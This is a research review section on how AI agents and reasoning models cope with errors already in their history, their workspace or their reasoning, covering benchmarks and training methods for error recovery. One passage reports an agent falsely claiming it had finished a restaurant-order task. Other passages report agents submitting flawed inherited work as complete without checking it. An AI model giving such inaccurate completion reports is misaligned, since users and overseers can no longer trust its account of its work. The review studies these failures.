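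## Agents given a history or workspace that already contains mistakes

In most fault-injection tests, a run starts cleanly and one error is introduced partway through. Agents also have to continue from work that is already wrong. A coding agent may take over files that another agent has damaged, and any agent on a long task reads a history that includes its own mistakes. Reasoning training could help an agent resist earlier mistakes, so that they don't lead it to make more, or help it repair them. An agent that resists a mistake may still leave it uncorrected, and the best-known result in favour of reasoning models is only about resistance.

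### A running sum with wrong answers in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested resistance with a task that has very easy steps and requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

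The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from the length of the context. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises comes from self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

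For example, suppose the researchers change the second reply from 12 to 15.

| Turn | Word and its number | True total | Total in the model's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | cherry, 7 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | grape, −4 | 8 | (the model replies next) |

If the model now replies 11, it has correctly subtracted 4 from the wrong total of 15. Sinha and colleagues count this as correct because turn accuracy, the metric they use, measures only whether the latest update is right. A reply of 10 would be a new mistake, and self-conditioning makes such mistakes more common. A reply of 8 would correct the total, but the definition, read literally, counts it as wrong because the change from 15 is −7, not −4.

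Larger instruct models did better when the history was correct, and Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers made more of the earlier replies wrong. Greater size therefore helped the models avoid errors caused by a long context, but it did not make them less sensitive to errors already in the history.

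With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking fixes self-conditioning, and it did on this task.

This is strong evidence of resistance but not of repair. A model can have perfect turn accuracy while reporting a total that has been wrong since turn 2, and a model that kept restoring the true total would have scored badly if the measure were applied literally. Sinha and colleagues also read the models' thinking and found that it did not refer to replies from earlier turns, so the models gave no sign of looking for mistakes in those replies or correcting them.

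### Why thinking might protect a model

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this protection against earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning may make a model pursue the right answer rather than the most likely continuation of its context, which after many wrong replies is another wrong reply. Or the protection may come from the software, which deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently.

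Training can't be the whole explanation, because the same Qwen3 models self-conditioned when thinking was switched off. Writing out reasoning isn't enough either, since Google's Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to think step by step. But the researchers had to leave earlier reasoning in Gemma's history, because the models otherwise stopped reasoning after a few turns. Gemma therefore differed from Qwen3 with thinking in both its training and its context, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

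The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns of its history, and it improved further as they kept fewer turns. This works because the model needs only the latest total from the past. Removing earlier turns is riskier in a task like booking a trip, where the agent still needs the travel dates.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total on every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the new number. Gemma models with step-by-step reasoning improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models, which had resisted earlier errors best, barely improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making arithmetic errors in the recalculation.

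To see whether self-conditioning matters outside this artificial task, the researchers examined published annotations of failed agent runs. They estimate that a similar pattern accounts for about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. Their examples include agents stuck in loops of reworded searches. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results because the researchers did not alter the histories, so they can't tell whether an agent repeated a failed search because of the earlier failures in its history or because it couldn't generate a better search.

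In a later experiment, a model failed to repair an error that didn't disrupt its next step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records with thinking off and begin each reply with a count of the records so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When each later message included the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. Each update in the uncorrected runs correctly added one, so turn accuracy would have been perfect despite the wrong total. The reminder also supplied the right number, so the model could recover without working out what had gone wrong.

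### Wrong drafts of the same solution

Thinking protects a model less well when the earlier mistake is a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows the published scores averaged over four sets of hard competition maths questions.

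| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Qwen3-32B's score fell by about 16 points when it was given a single wrong draft, although a history of wrong totals had not hurt Qwen3 thinking models. One plausible reason is that a wrong total contains no argument, whereas a wrong proof does, and the model can repeat its reasoning. With wrong totals, the model can still look up the next word's number in the dictionary. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points. Each set has 10 to 21 questions, so losses that small are hard to distinguish from chance, but these two models were clearly more resistant than the open-weight ones.

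Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. On most tasks, accuracy was still well below the score without a draft. The researchers looked for the cause in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They measured how similar two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other. The solutions the models produced after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it in structure than those they produced without a draft.

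When the researchers kept only the runs in which the model had itself recognised that the draft was wrong, OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered most of the loss and sometimes beat their score without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. This selection favours the models because it leaves out the runs in which the model failed to reject the draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a cruder form of the same effect with multiple-choice questions. More than 75 per cent of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context, even though the experimenters had picked those mistakes at random.

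### Terminal sessions that another model failed

When an agent works with files and databases, earlier mistakes also change its workspace. The agent then has to repair the damage they caused as well as resist their influence, because the task fails if a broken file is not fixed.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of how well agents recover from another model's mistakes. Letta, which makes software for long-running agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and kept the failed sessions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 then took over, each starting with GPT-4o mini's commands and the machine it had altered. The five models averaged 26.3 per cent in the original Terminal-Bench setting and 11.2 per cent on Recovery-Bench.

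The ranking changed in recovery too. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean score, at 34.8 per cent, but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2 per cent on clean runs and came first in recovery. o4-mini had the lowest clean score but did much better than GPT-4.1 in recovery. *Recovery-Bench*, the conference version, likewise reports that GPT-5 underperformed in clean settings and improved significantly in recovery. Since GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models and GPT-4.1 is not, these changes suggest that reasoning training helps more with inherited mistakes than with fresh tasks. However, the models differ in many other ways, so this is not a matched comparison.

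The fall from 26.3 to 11.2 per cent probably overstates the harm from inherited mistakes. Letta gives the clean scores for the original Terminal-Bench setting and doesn't state that they cover only the tasks GPT-4o mini failed. If they cover the full benchmark, the clean average includes easier tasks that the recovery average leaves out. In the extreme case where the stronger models solved every task that GPT-4o mini solved, a GPT-4o mini score of 17 per cent would be enough to explain the whole drop, because the stronger models' clean average on the remaining tasks would be (26.3 − 17) / (100 − 17), or 11.2 per cent. The overlap was surely less complete, so some of the fall is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

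Selection is a weaker explanation for the change in ranking, though models can rank differently on hard tasks than on easy ones. GPT-5's low clean score is another reason for caution, since a model that does unusually badly in one setting has more room to move up the ranking in another. The software around the model also affects scores. Three weeks earlier, Letta (2025) had reported 42.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench for its own agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, nearly eight points above the same model's clean score in the Recovery-Bench comparison.

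### The same agents on the same tasks from a clean start

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) controls for task difficulty by running every agent twice on each task, once from a clean start and once from the work of an agent that had failed it. Both runs used the same request and the same hidden tests to decide success. The benchmark has 198 failed starting states from 111 tasks, most of them from DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks in real code repositories, and the rest from Terminal-Bench. Three cheaper open-weight models produced the failed work.

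Li and colleagues kept only attempts that the earlier agent had submitted as complete. The new agent received the request and the altered workspace, with no history and no hint that anything was wrong, so the inherited work was a silent fault in fault-injection terms.

When agents started from inherited work instead of a clean start, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench, depending on the agent. The five agents included GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K2.8, all at their highest reasoning setting. Their ranking on DeepSWE reversed between the two conditions. Each agent faced the same tasks in both conditions, so harder tasks can't explain the losses. The Terminal-Bench results support Letta's claim that inherited work does damage, but they cover only 21 tasks.

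The size of the losses is surprising because most of the inherited work was nearly right. The median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests, and about half of the states failed only one to three of them. An agent that discarded the inherited work and started over should have matched its clean score, apart from the time it lost. Instead, the agents mostly kept what they found. In 58.9 to 88.2 per cent of their failed DeepSWE runs, they submitted work that failed the same tests as at the start, though they passed most of those tests from a clean repository. In one case, the agent inspected the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted without changing any files, leaving 11 hidden tests failing. The same agent had passed all 11 from a clean start.

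Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent lets the inherited work define what remains to be done instead of checking that work against the request. The agents could write the missing code, so their weakness is in detecting that it's missing. Similarly, Tyen and colleagues found in 2023 that models were much better at correcting errors in written solutions than at locating them. The agents of 2026 are far more capable and think at length, but even high reasoning effort didn't make them check. SWE-Residual has no runs with thinking off, so we can't tell from it whether thinking reduced the losses.

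Agents also overlook errors when they can see the history that produced them. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs on desktop computers by six agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. They located the step that caused each failure and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. An agent then took over at that step or up to 25 steps later, with the earlier steps presented as its own history.

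No agent detected more than 44 per cent of the errors at any takeover point. No agent solved more than 25.5 per cent of the tasks, even when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Kimi-K3 detected at most 18.5 per cent of the errors in its own failed runs, although it solves 66.9 per cent of tasks from a clean start on the benchmark from which Hu and colleagues built theirs. The gap between these two figures doesn't measure how much the inherited error reduces performance, because the recovery workflows are longer and combine several of the original tasks.

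Most errors in these runs were bad decisions, such as using records from the wrong year. The first visible sign of a mistake appeared a median of 17 steps after it was made. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on anyway, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished. The agents could see only the last 20 screenshots, so the evidence of a mistake had often left their context before its consequences appeared. Tests that inject an obvious fault and look for an immediate response miss this kind of failure.

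### What the history tells the next agent

Letta gave some agents only the altered workspace, others a summary of the earlier commands as well, and others the full list of commands. Agents scored best with the workspace alone and worst with the full list. If the three groups faced the same failed sessions, as the design implies, differences in difficulty don't affect this comparison. The result fits self-conditioning, in that a detailed record of failure might lead to more failure, but it could also reflect the burden of reading a long and unhelpful transcript.

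Later studies give less reason to think that more history is harmful in general. *ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through tasks from τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and AppWorld (a benchmark of simulated everyday apps) and has them resume from the live workspace. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average success fell from 41.7 per cent in uninterrupted runs to 28.0 per cent in resumed ones. A structured summary alone beat a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 comparisons. This is only slight evidence that the full history hurts, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least that favourable to the summary alone about a quarter of the time. The interrupted work also need not contain mistakes, so the fall in success measures the harm from losing one's place more than the harm from inheriting errors. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and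 colleagues, 2026), a structured record of earlier work helped all six models find relevant evidence in a code repository and helped most of them continue the work.

The content of the history may matter more than its length. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the history from that of the workspace, using a planning task in which an agent fills the squares of a grid, for example with a meal for each slot in a weekly plan. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, changed only the history, leaving the wrong value in the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored the share of the next few unfinished or incorrect squares that the new agent got right.

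| History given to the new agent | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note naming the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Rewriting the history made recovery worse, even though the rewritten version contained the correct value. An agent has little reason to return to a square that its history shows as already filled correctly. This probably explains only part of the loss, because more than half of it occurred on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

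The running sum gave the opposite result. Replacing wrong answers with right ones restored accuracy there, because the only errors were in the text the model read. In the grid, the same kind of cleaning hides an error that still needs fixing. Software that shortens or tidies an agent's history could therefore help the agent resist past mistakes while making it less likely to repair them. Such mismatches between history and workspace also arise in ordinary runs. Of 1,074 ordinary runs in which an agent had declared the planning task finished, 393 left a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved.

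The note that named the mistake and gave the correct value for that square raised the score by 15.2 points compared with the empty note, but 11.6 of those points came from that square alone. In a separate experiment, a note that identified the wrong action without giving the right value had no clear effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could use a correction they were given, but showed little ability to produce one when told only where the error was. Most runs also reached the 24-step limit, which may have left too few steps to search for the right value.

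Pakhomov and colleagues then used AppWorld to vary the workspace as well. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They either kept or removed the change, and either kept the confirmation message or replaced it with an error stating that nothing had changed. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
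|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

Agents did better when the message was true. A false report of failure resembles the lost acknowledgements in UndoBench and caused the same kind of damage. When the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51.25 per cent of runs, compared with 3.75 per cent after a true report of success. An agent that checked the database before acting would have performed about equally well whichever message it read.

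The experiment also covered six other models, and newer models showed no sign of relying less on such messages. Pakhomov and colleagues measured how much the benefit of a success message depended on whether the database change had really been made. The difference was 27 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 together, and 62 points for both GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026. Only GPT-4o mini showed no clear effect even at the looser of the two statistical thresholds, but it repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the message or the database's contents, so this result isn't evidence that it checked. The models' overall success rates differ, so the effect sizes can't be used to rank them, but seven of the eight relied on the history for the state of the database.

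## Errors planted in a model's reasoning, and training meant to teach correction

Besides altering an agent's history, researchers have planted errors in the middle of a model's own reasoning and let it continue. These experiments use maths, logic and general-knowledge questions without tools, so they resemble an agent's work less closely. But they let researchers see what a model does immediately after an error. Other researchers have tried to train models to correct errors, which helps show what ordinary reasoning training does and doesn't teach.

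### Solutions altered partway through

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models start solving maths problems and stopped each after 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). A separate model then put an error into each opening, for example by changing 1.5 to 15. Each original model continued from its altered opening as if it had written it, with no hint that anything was wrong. In another condition, all seven models continued the same set of altered openings, written by a model outside the test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

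| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own opening | GSM8K, error in another model's opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
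| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

QwQ and R1 are reasoning models and the others are instruct models. R1 kept 93 per cent of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, while the three smallest models kept 11 to 13 per cent. R1 is also by far the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, so its advantage could come from reasoning training, size, or both.

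QwQ is more informative because it can be compared with Qwen 2.5 72B, an instruct model from the same developer that is more than twice as large. When the error was in each model's own opening, QwQ solved 66.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the instruct model solved 41.8 per cent. When another model had written the opening, QwQ's score fell to 24.0 per cent and the instruct model's hardly changed. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ's self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing. An agent constantly reads text in other styles, such as tool results, so this self-checking might not help it much.

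Some instruct models corrected errors too. In one problem, the planted error changed an overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5. Llama 3.3 first calculated with 1.5, then pointed out that the problem said 1.2 and redid the sum. Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have. That fits the two instruct models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the smaller ones had little to amplify. (The researchers reached most of the models through commercial services and could not confirm that every service let a model continue from supplied text as intended.)

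*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) is a larger study, covering nine reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off at one of five points, and altered it in one of seven ways. Five of the changes added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another topic. The other two were harmless, either adding a correct step by another model or rewording everything written so far. Each model then continued the altered reasoning eight times.

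Every model except the smallest nearly always reached the right answer in most of its eight continuations. The table shows four sizes of one family and a later version of QwQ. The accuracy figures are for logic problems with one or five wrong steps planted 30 per cent of the way through, and the last two columns give the change in reasoning length in the main experiments.

| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five | Added length, wrong step | Added length, Wikipedia text |
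|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | 32% | 665% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 94.2% | 84.9% | 9% | 124% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 10% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 98.9% | 94.7% | 14% | 159% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 16% | 167% |

Recovery clearly improved with size within this family, though most of the improvement came between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The test used only problems that every model had solved, so the larger models weren't answering harder questions. But the smallest model might have failed some of them on another try without a planted error, so its further drop from 63.4 to 45.6 per cent is better evidence that the errors did harm.

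The added length suggests that most models did not recover by repeatedly starting over, which counts against extra exploration as the main explanation here. A model that started the problem again after an error halfway through would write about 50 per cent more, but a wrong step added only 16 per cent on average. That average excludes Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which wrote about five times as much even after a harmless correct step. Irrelevant text added much more length than a wrong step, although it contained nothing that could lead to a wrong answer.

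After most of the alterations, the models often wrote sentences such as "Wait, no". About 15 per cent of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed such doubt. The share rose after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the reasoning instead halved the rate of doubt and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it was meant to preserve the content. Like QwQ's trouble with another model's openings, this suggests that checking depends partly on style. However, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of problems solved in most continuations by less than one percentage point, so expressing doubt may be more a sign of recovery than its cause.

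These nine models are all reasoning models, so altering their reasoning can't show what reasoning training contributed. To examine that, von Recum and colleagues gave a wider set of models the test Tyen and colleagues had used in 2023, in which a model must locate the first error in a written solution. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 64 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and GPT-4 in 17 to 62 per cent. The difference was less consistent between the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3, a matched pair with 30 billion parameters. The thinking version scored about 20 percentage points higher on logical deduction and 23 higher on matching brackets, but less than one point higher on multistep arithmetic and on tracking shuffled objects. It scored 48 points higher on sorting words, but the instruct version scored only 2.8 per cent on that task, less than a 1.5-billion-parameter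 model, so something other than ability may explain the gap.

This is fairly direct evidence that newer models are better at finding errors, which was the main weakness in 2023. But in the test, the models are told to look for an error, and an agent with a silent fault gets no such instruction.

### Open correction and silent bypass

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error by correcting the error or by ignoring it. Jia and Mu illustrate the difference with a problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The model's original reasoning includes the step 5 + 3 = 8. They change this step so that the person buys 7 more apples and 5 + 7 = 12, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.

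| Outcome | How the model continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open correction | It points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and recalculates | 8 |
| Silent bypass | It says that she has 8 apples and doesn't mention the 7 or the 12 | 8 |
| Error propagation | It says that she now has 12 apples | 12 |

Only open correction is evidence of self-verification, because the model compares the written step with the problem and replaces it. A model that reaches 8 without mentioning the error may have worked out the answer directly from the question, regardless of the altered step, or it may have noticed the error, and we can't tell which from its text.

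The difference matters for agents because a model can bypass an error only if it has another way to get the answer. The apple problem remains in the context, so the model can always add 5 and 3 again. But if a flight search returns a false price, the agent can't calculate the true one from the user's request.

Jia and Mu tested two instruct models and one reasoning model on GSM8K, on general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU, and on harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They planted errors only in solutions that were originally correct. The table shows how often the planted error led to a wrong answer.

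| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (instruct) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruct) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On GSM8K, Gemma, an instruct model, reached the right answer about 96 per cent of the time, but it openly corrected the planted error in only 1.6 per cent of continuations and bypassed it in 94.5 per cent. Scoring answers alone would have given it nearly full marks for recovery, despite almost no sign of checking.

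Bypassing errors became less reliable as problems got harder. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a multistep arithmetic task, Gemma gave a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters had solved all of their problems, so the larger models could probably have bypassed many of the errors.

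The reasoning model carried errors forward much less often on the two harder sets, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The errors were planted in the solution it wrote out after its thinking phase, so it may only have needed to repeat an answer it had already found. The test also required it to have solved the problem correctly first, which it did on only 20.2 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. The three models also come from different families.

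Jia and Mu also report more open correction in the reasoning model, at 10.9 per cent on GSM8K and 46.0 per cent on MMLU. These figures depend on how a judge model distinguishes open correction from bypass. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, the share of bypasses among Gemma's continuations that did not carry the error forward ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two human annotators, who agreed on 97.4 per cent of 500 cases, found that the judge had counted too many bypasses as corrections under the original instructions. They never disagreed about which continuations had carried the error forward, so the figures in the table are more reliable.

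Recovery rates also depend heavily on how researchers plant the error. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered incorrectly on 3.9 per cent of Jia and Mu's altered GSM8K solutions, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed 87.9 per cent of the time in Silver and colleagues' test. Jia and Mu changed one number or operator, whereas Silver and colleagues had a strong model write the error, which may have made it harder to ignore. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

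### Training a second attempt

By 2024 researchers were trying to train models to make the kind of corrections that prompting had failed to produce. The best-known attempt is SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model solves a problem, receives a fixed instruction saying there might be an error, and writes a second solution without being told whether the first was right.

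Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, on the first attempt and 41.4 per cent on the second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers on 4.6 per cent of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They paired wrong solutions with right ones and trained the model to produce the right solution after the wrong one. After training, the model's second attempts were 1.8 points more accurate than its first, mostly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, the second attempt never changed the outcome.

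They identify two reasons for this. The first is distribution shift, meaning that the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the trained model makes. In their tests, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is behaviour collapse. The model can score well by writing the best first answer it can and leaving it unchanged, so it never learns to revise.

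SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts, which addresses distribution shift. It addresses behaviour collapse by training in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so the model has to improve by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

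SCoRe improved self-correction over the original models by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For MATH, this implies that accuracy on the second attempt went from 11.2 points below the first to about 4.4 points above it. But a model that stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, and fixed no more errors than before, would have gained 15.8 points, so the 15.6-point gain doesn't by itself show that the model found more of its mistakes.

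### Why practice on planted errors did not transfer

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from supervised training on planted errors. They used four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, where a program can produce errors very similar to a model's own. For example, one step of a multiplication adds 9,872 and 86,380, which should give 96,252. The training text gives 106,252, followed by an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct sum. They trained the model to write the acknowledgment and the correction, but not the wrong sum. One in five training solutions contained one to four planted errors.

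The three models, with 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, learned to notice planted errors. Wu and colleagues then tested them on natural errors, made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94 per cent of planted errors but only 8 per cent of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83 per cent of planted errors and 20 per cent of natural ones. Qwen2.5 noticed 78 per cent of natural errors on multiplication, but it corrected only 40 per cent, compared with 99 per cent of planted ones. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

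The planted errors seem fairly realistic. For each model, the researchers took 100 multiplication solutions in which it had gone wrong and generated 10,000 planted errors for the step where it did. The model's exact mistake appeared among them at least once in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. The researchers also considered whether checking a step might be as hard as getting it right. This could explain the failure on multiplication, but not the same drop on Sudoku, where a move is easy to check.

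Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way natural errors depend on context, but they leave the exact mechanism open. A plausible one is that a planted error lands at a random step, often one the model would have got right. The model's own calculation then differs from the text, which makes the error easy to notice. A natural error occurs where the model's calculation goes wrong. If the model repeats that calculation to check its work, it will probably get the same wrong result and see nothing to correct.

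The same problem affects the experiments on altered reasoning. A model that recovers from 99 per cent of planted errors may catch far fewer of its own. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may have been unusually easy to correct. The gap may be smaller in large reasoning models than in these very small ones, but we can't tell from the altered-reasoning studies because they contain no natural errors.

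Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works better because it trains a model on its own mistakes. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not train any models with reinforcement learning on these two tasks. Their support for the claim that reinforcement learning works better comes from other work, including SCoRe.

### Training agents on tool failures

A timeout looks the same whichever model receives it, so a planted timeout can exactly match a real one. Training on planted, explicit tool failures should therefore transfer better than training on planted reasoning errors such as arithmetic mistakes, at least when the real failures are of the same kinds.

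*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training on four models, with more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80 per cent of which included a tool failure and a recovery. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries using a list of more than 55 failures and suitable responses, such as waiting before retrying after a server error or stopping after a refused permission. When the trained agent encounters a tool failure in use, the system also looks up the most similar failure in the list and supplies the listed response.

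Gemma 3 12B went from recovering from 23.75 per cent of failures to 89.68 per cent (89.86 in the paper's abstract). The average run grew from about 2.1 steps to 3.2, which is consistent with targeted retries rather than long trial and error.

Much of this gain came from the list, however. Without the lookup, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61.4 per cent of failures. A model without PALADIN's training that chose from a prepared set of recovery actions recovered from 76.34 per cent, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

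The test faults also closely resemble the training faults. The main test uses the same seven classes of error and the same style of task. GPT-5 again simulates the tools, and it grades the results using guidelines that specify the expected recovery. A second test takes its tasks from another benchmark, and Gemma scored almost as well there, with 86.09 per cent, but the simulator and grader were the same. Vuddanti and colleagues also describe a test with errors missing from the list. Its reported scores match the main results for all four models, apart from one task-success figure, so they add little independent evidence of generalisation. PALADIN shows that agents can learn standard responses to familiar faults in a simulator, but not that they would recover from an unfamiliar fault in a real service.

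*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on their own failed tool calls instead. It modifies GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which compares each attempt's score with the others in its group. If every attempt in a group fails with the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Fission-GRPO adds an error message to a failed call and has the model make a new group of attempts from that point. A second model writes the message. It is given the correct call but must describe the problem without revealing the answer, and human annotators judged that it succeeded in 96 of 100 cases.

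Qwen3-8B completed 28.75 per cent of the multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard before this training, 42.75 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 46.75 per cent after Fission-GRPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore produced 14 of the 18 points of improvement, and recovery practice added the other four. The best of the other GRPO variants without recovery practice reached 44.88 per cent, about two points less than Fission-GRPO.

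Zhang and colleagues also separate recovery from error avoidance, which few training studies do. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised the share of tasks completed without any error by 1.75 points and the success rate on tasks where an error had occurred by 5.7 points. They conclude that the gain came mainly from better recovery. If the first figure is a share of all tasks, error avoidance accounts for 1.75 of the four extra points and recovery for the other 2.25, which is a more even split than 1.75 to 5.7. Each model also made its own errors, so the two may have been recovering from errors on different tasks.

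Qwen3-8B gained four points over ordinary GRPO with specific error messages, but only 1.25 points when every failure got the same generic message. Extra computing power doesn't explain the gain, because Fission-GRPO still scored 2.4 to 5 points higher than ordinary GRPO when both had the same number of training updates.

The training tasks again resemble the test, since Zhang and colleagues modelled their tools on the leaderboard's. But they also tested the agents on τ-bench and τ²-bench, which use different tools and produce different errors. Fission-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in all five settings, by between 2.5 and 12.2 points. This is better evidence of transfer than PALADIN provides, but the scores are overall success rates, so the gains could come from either fewer errors or better recovery.

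### Correction as a by-product of reasoning training

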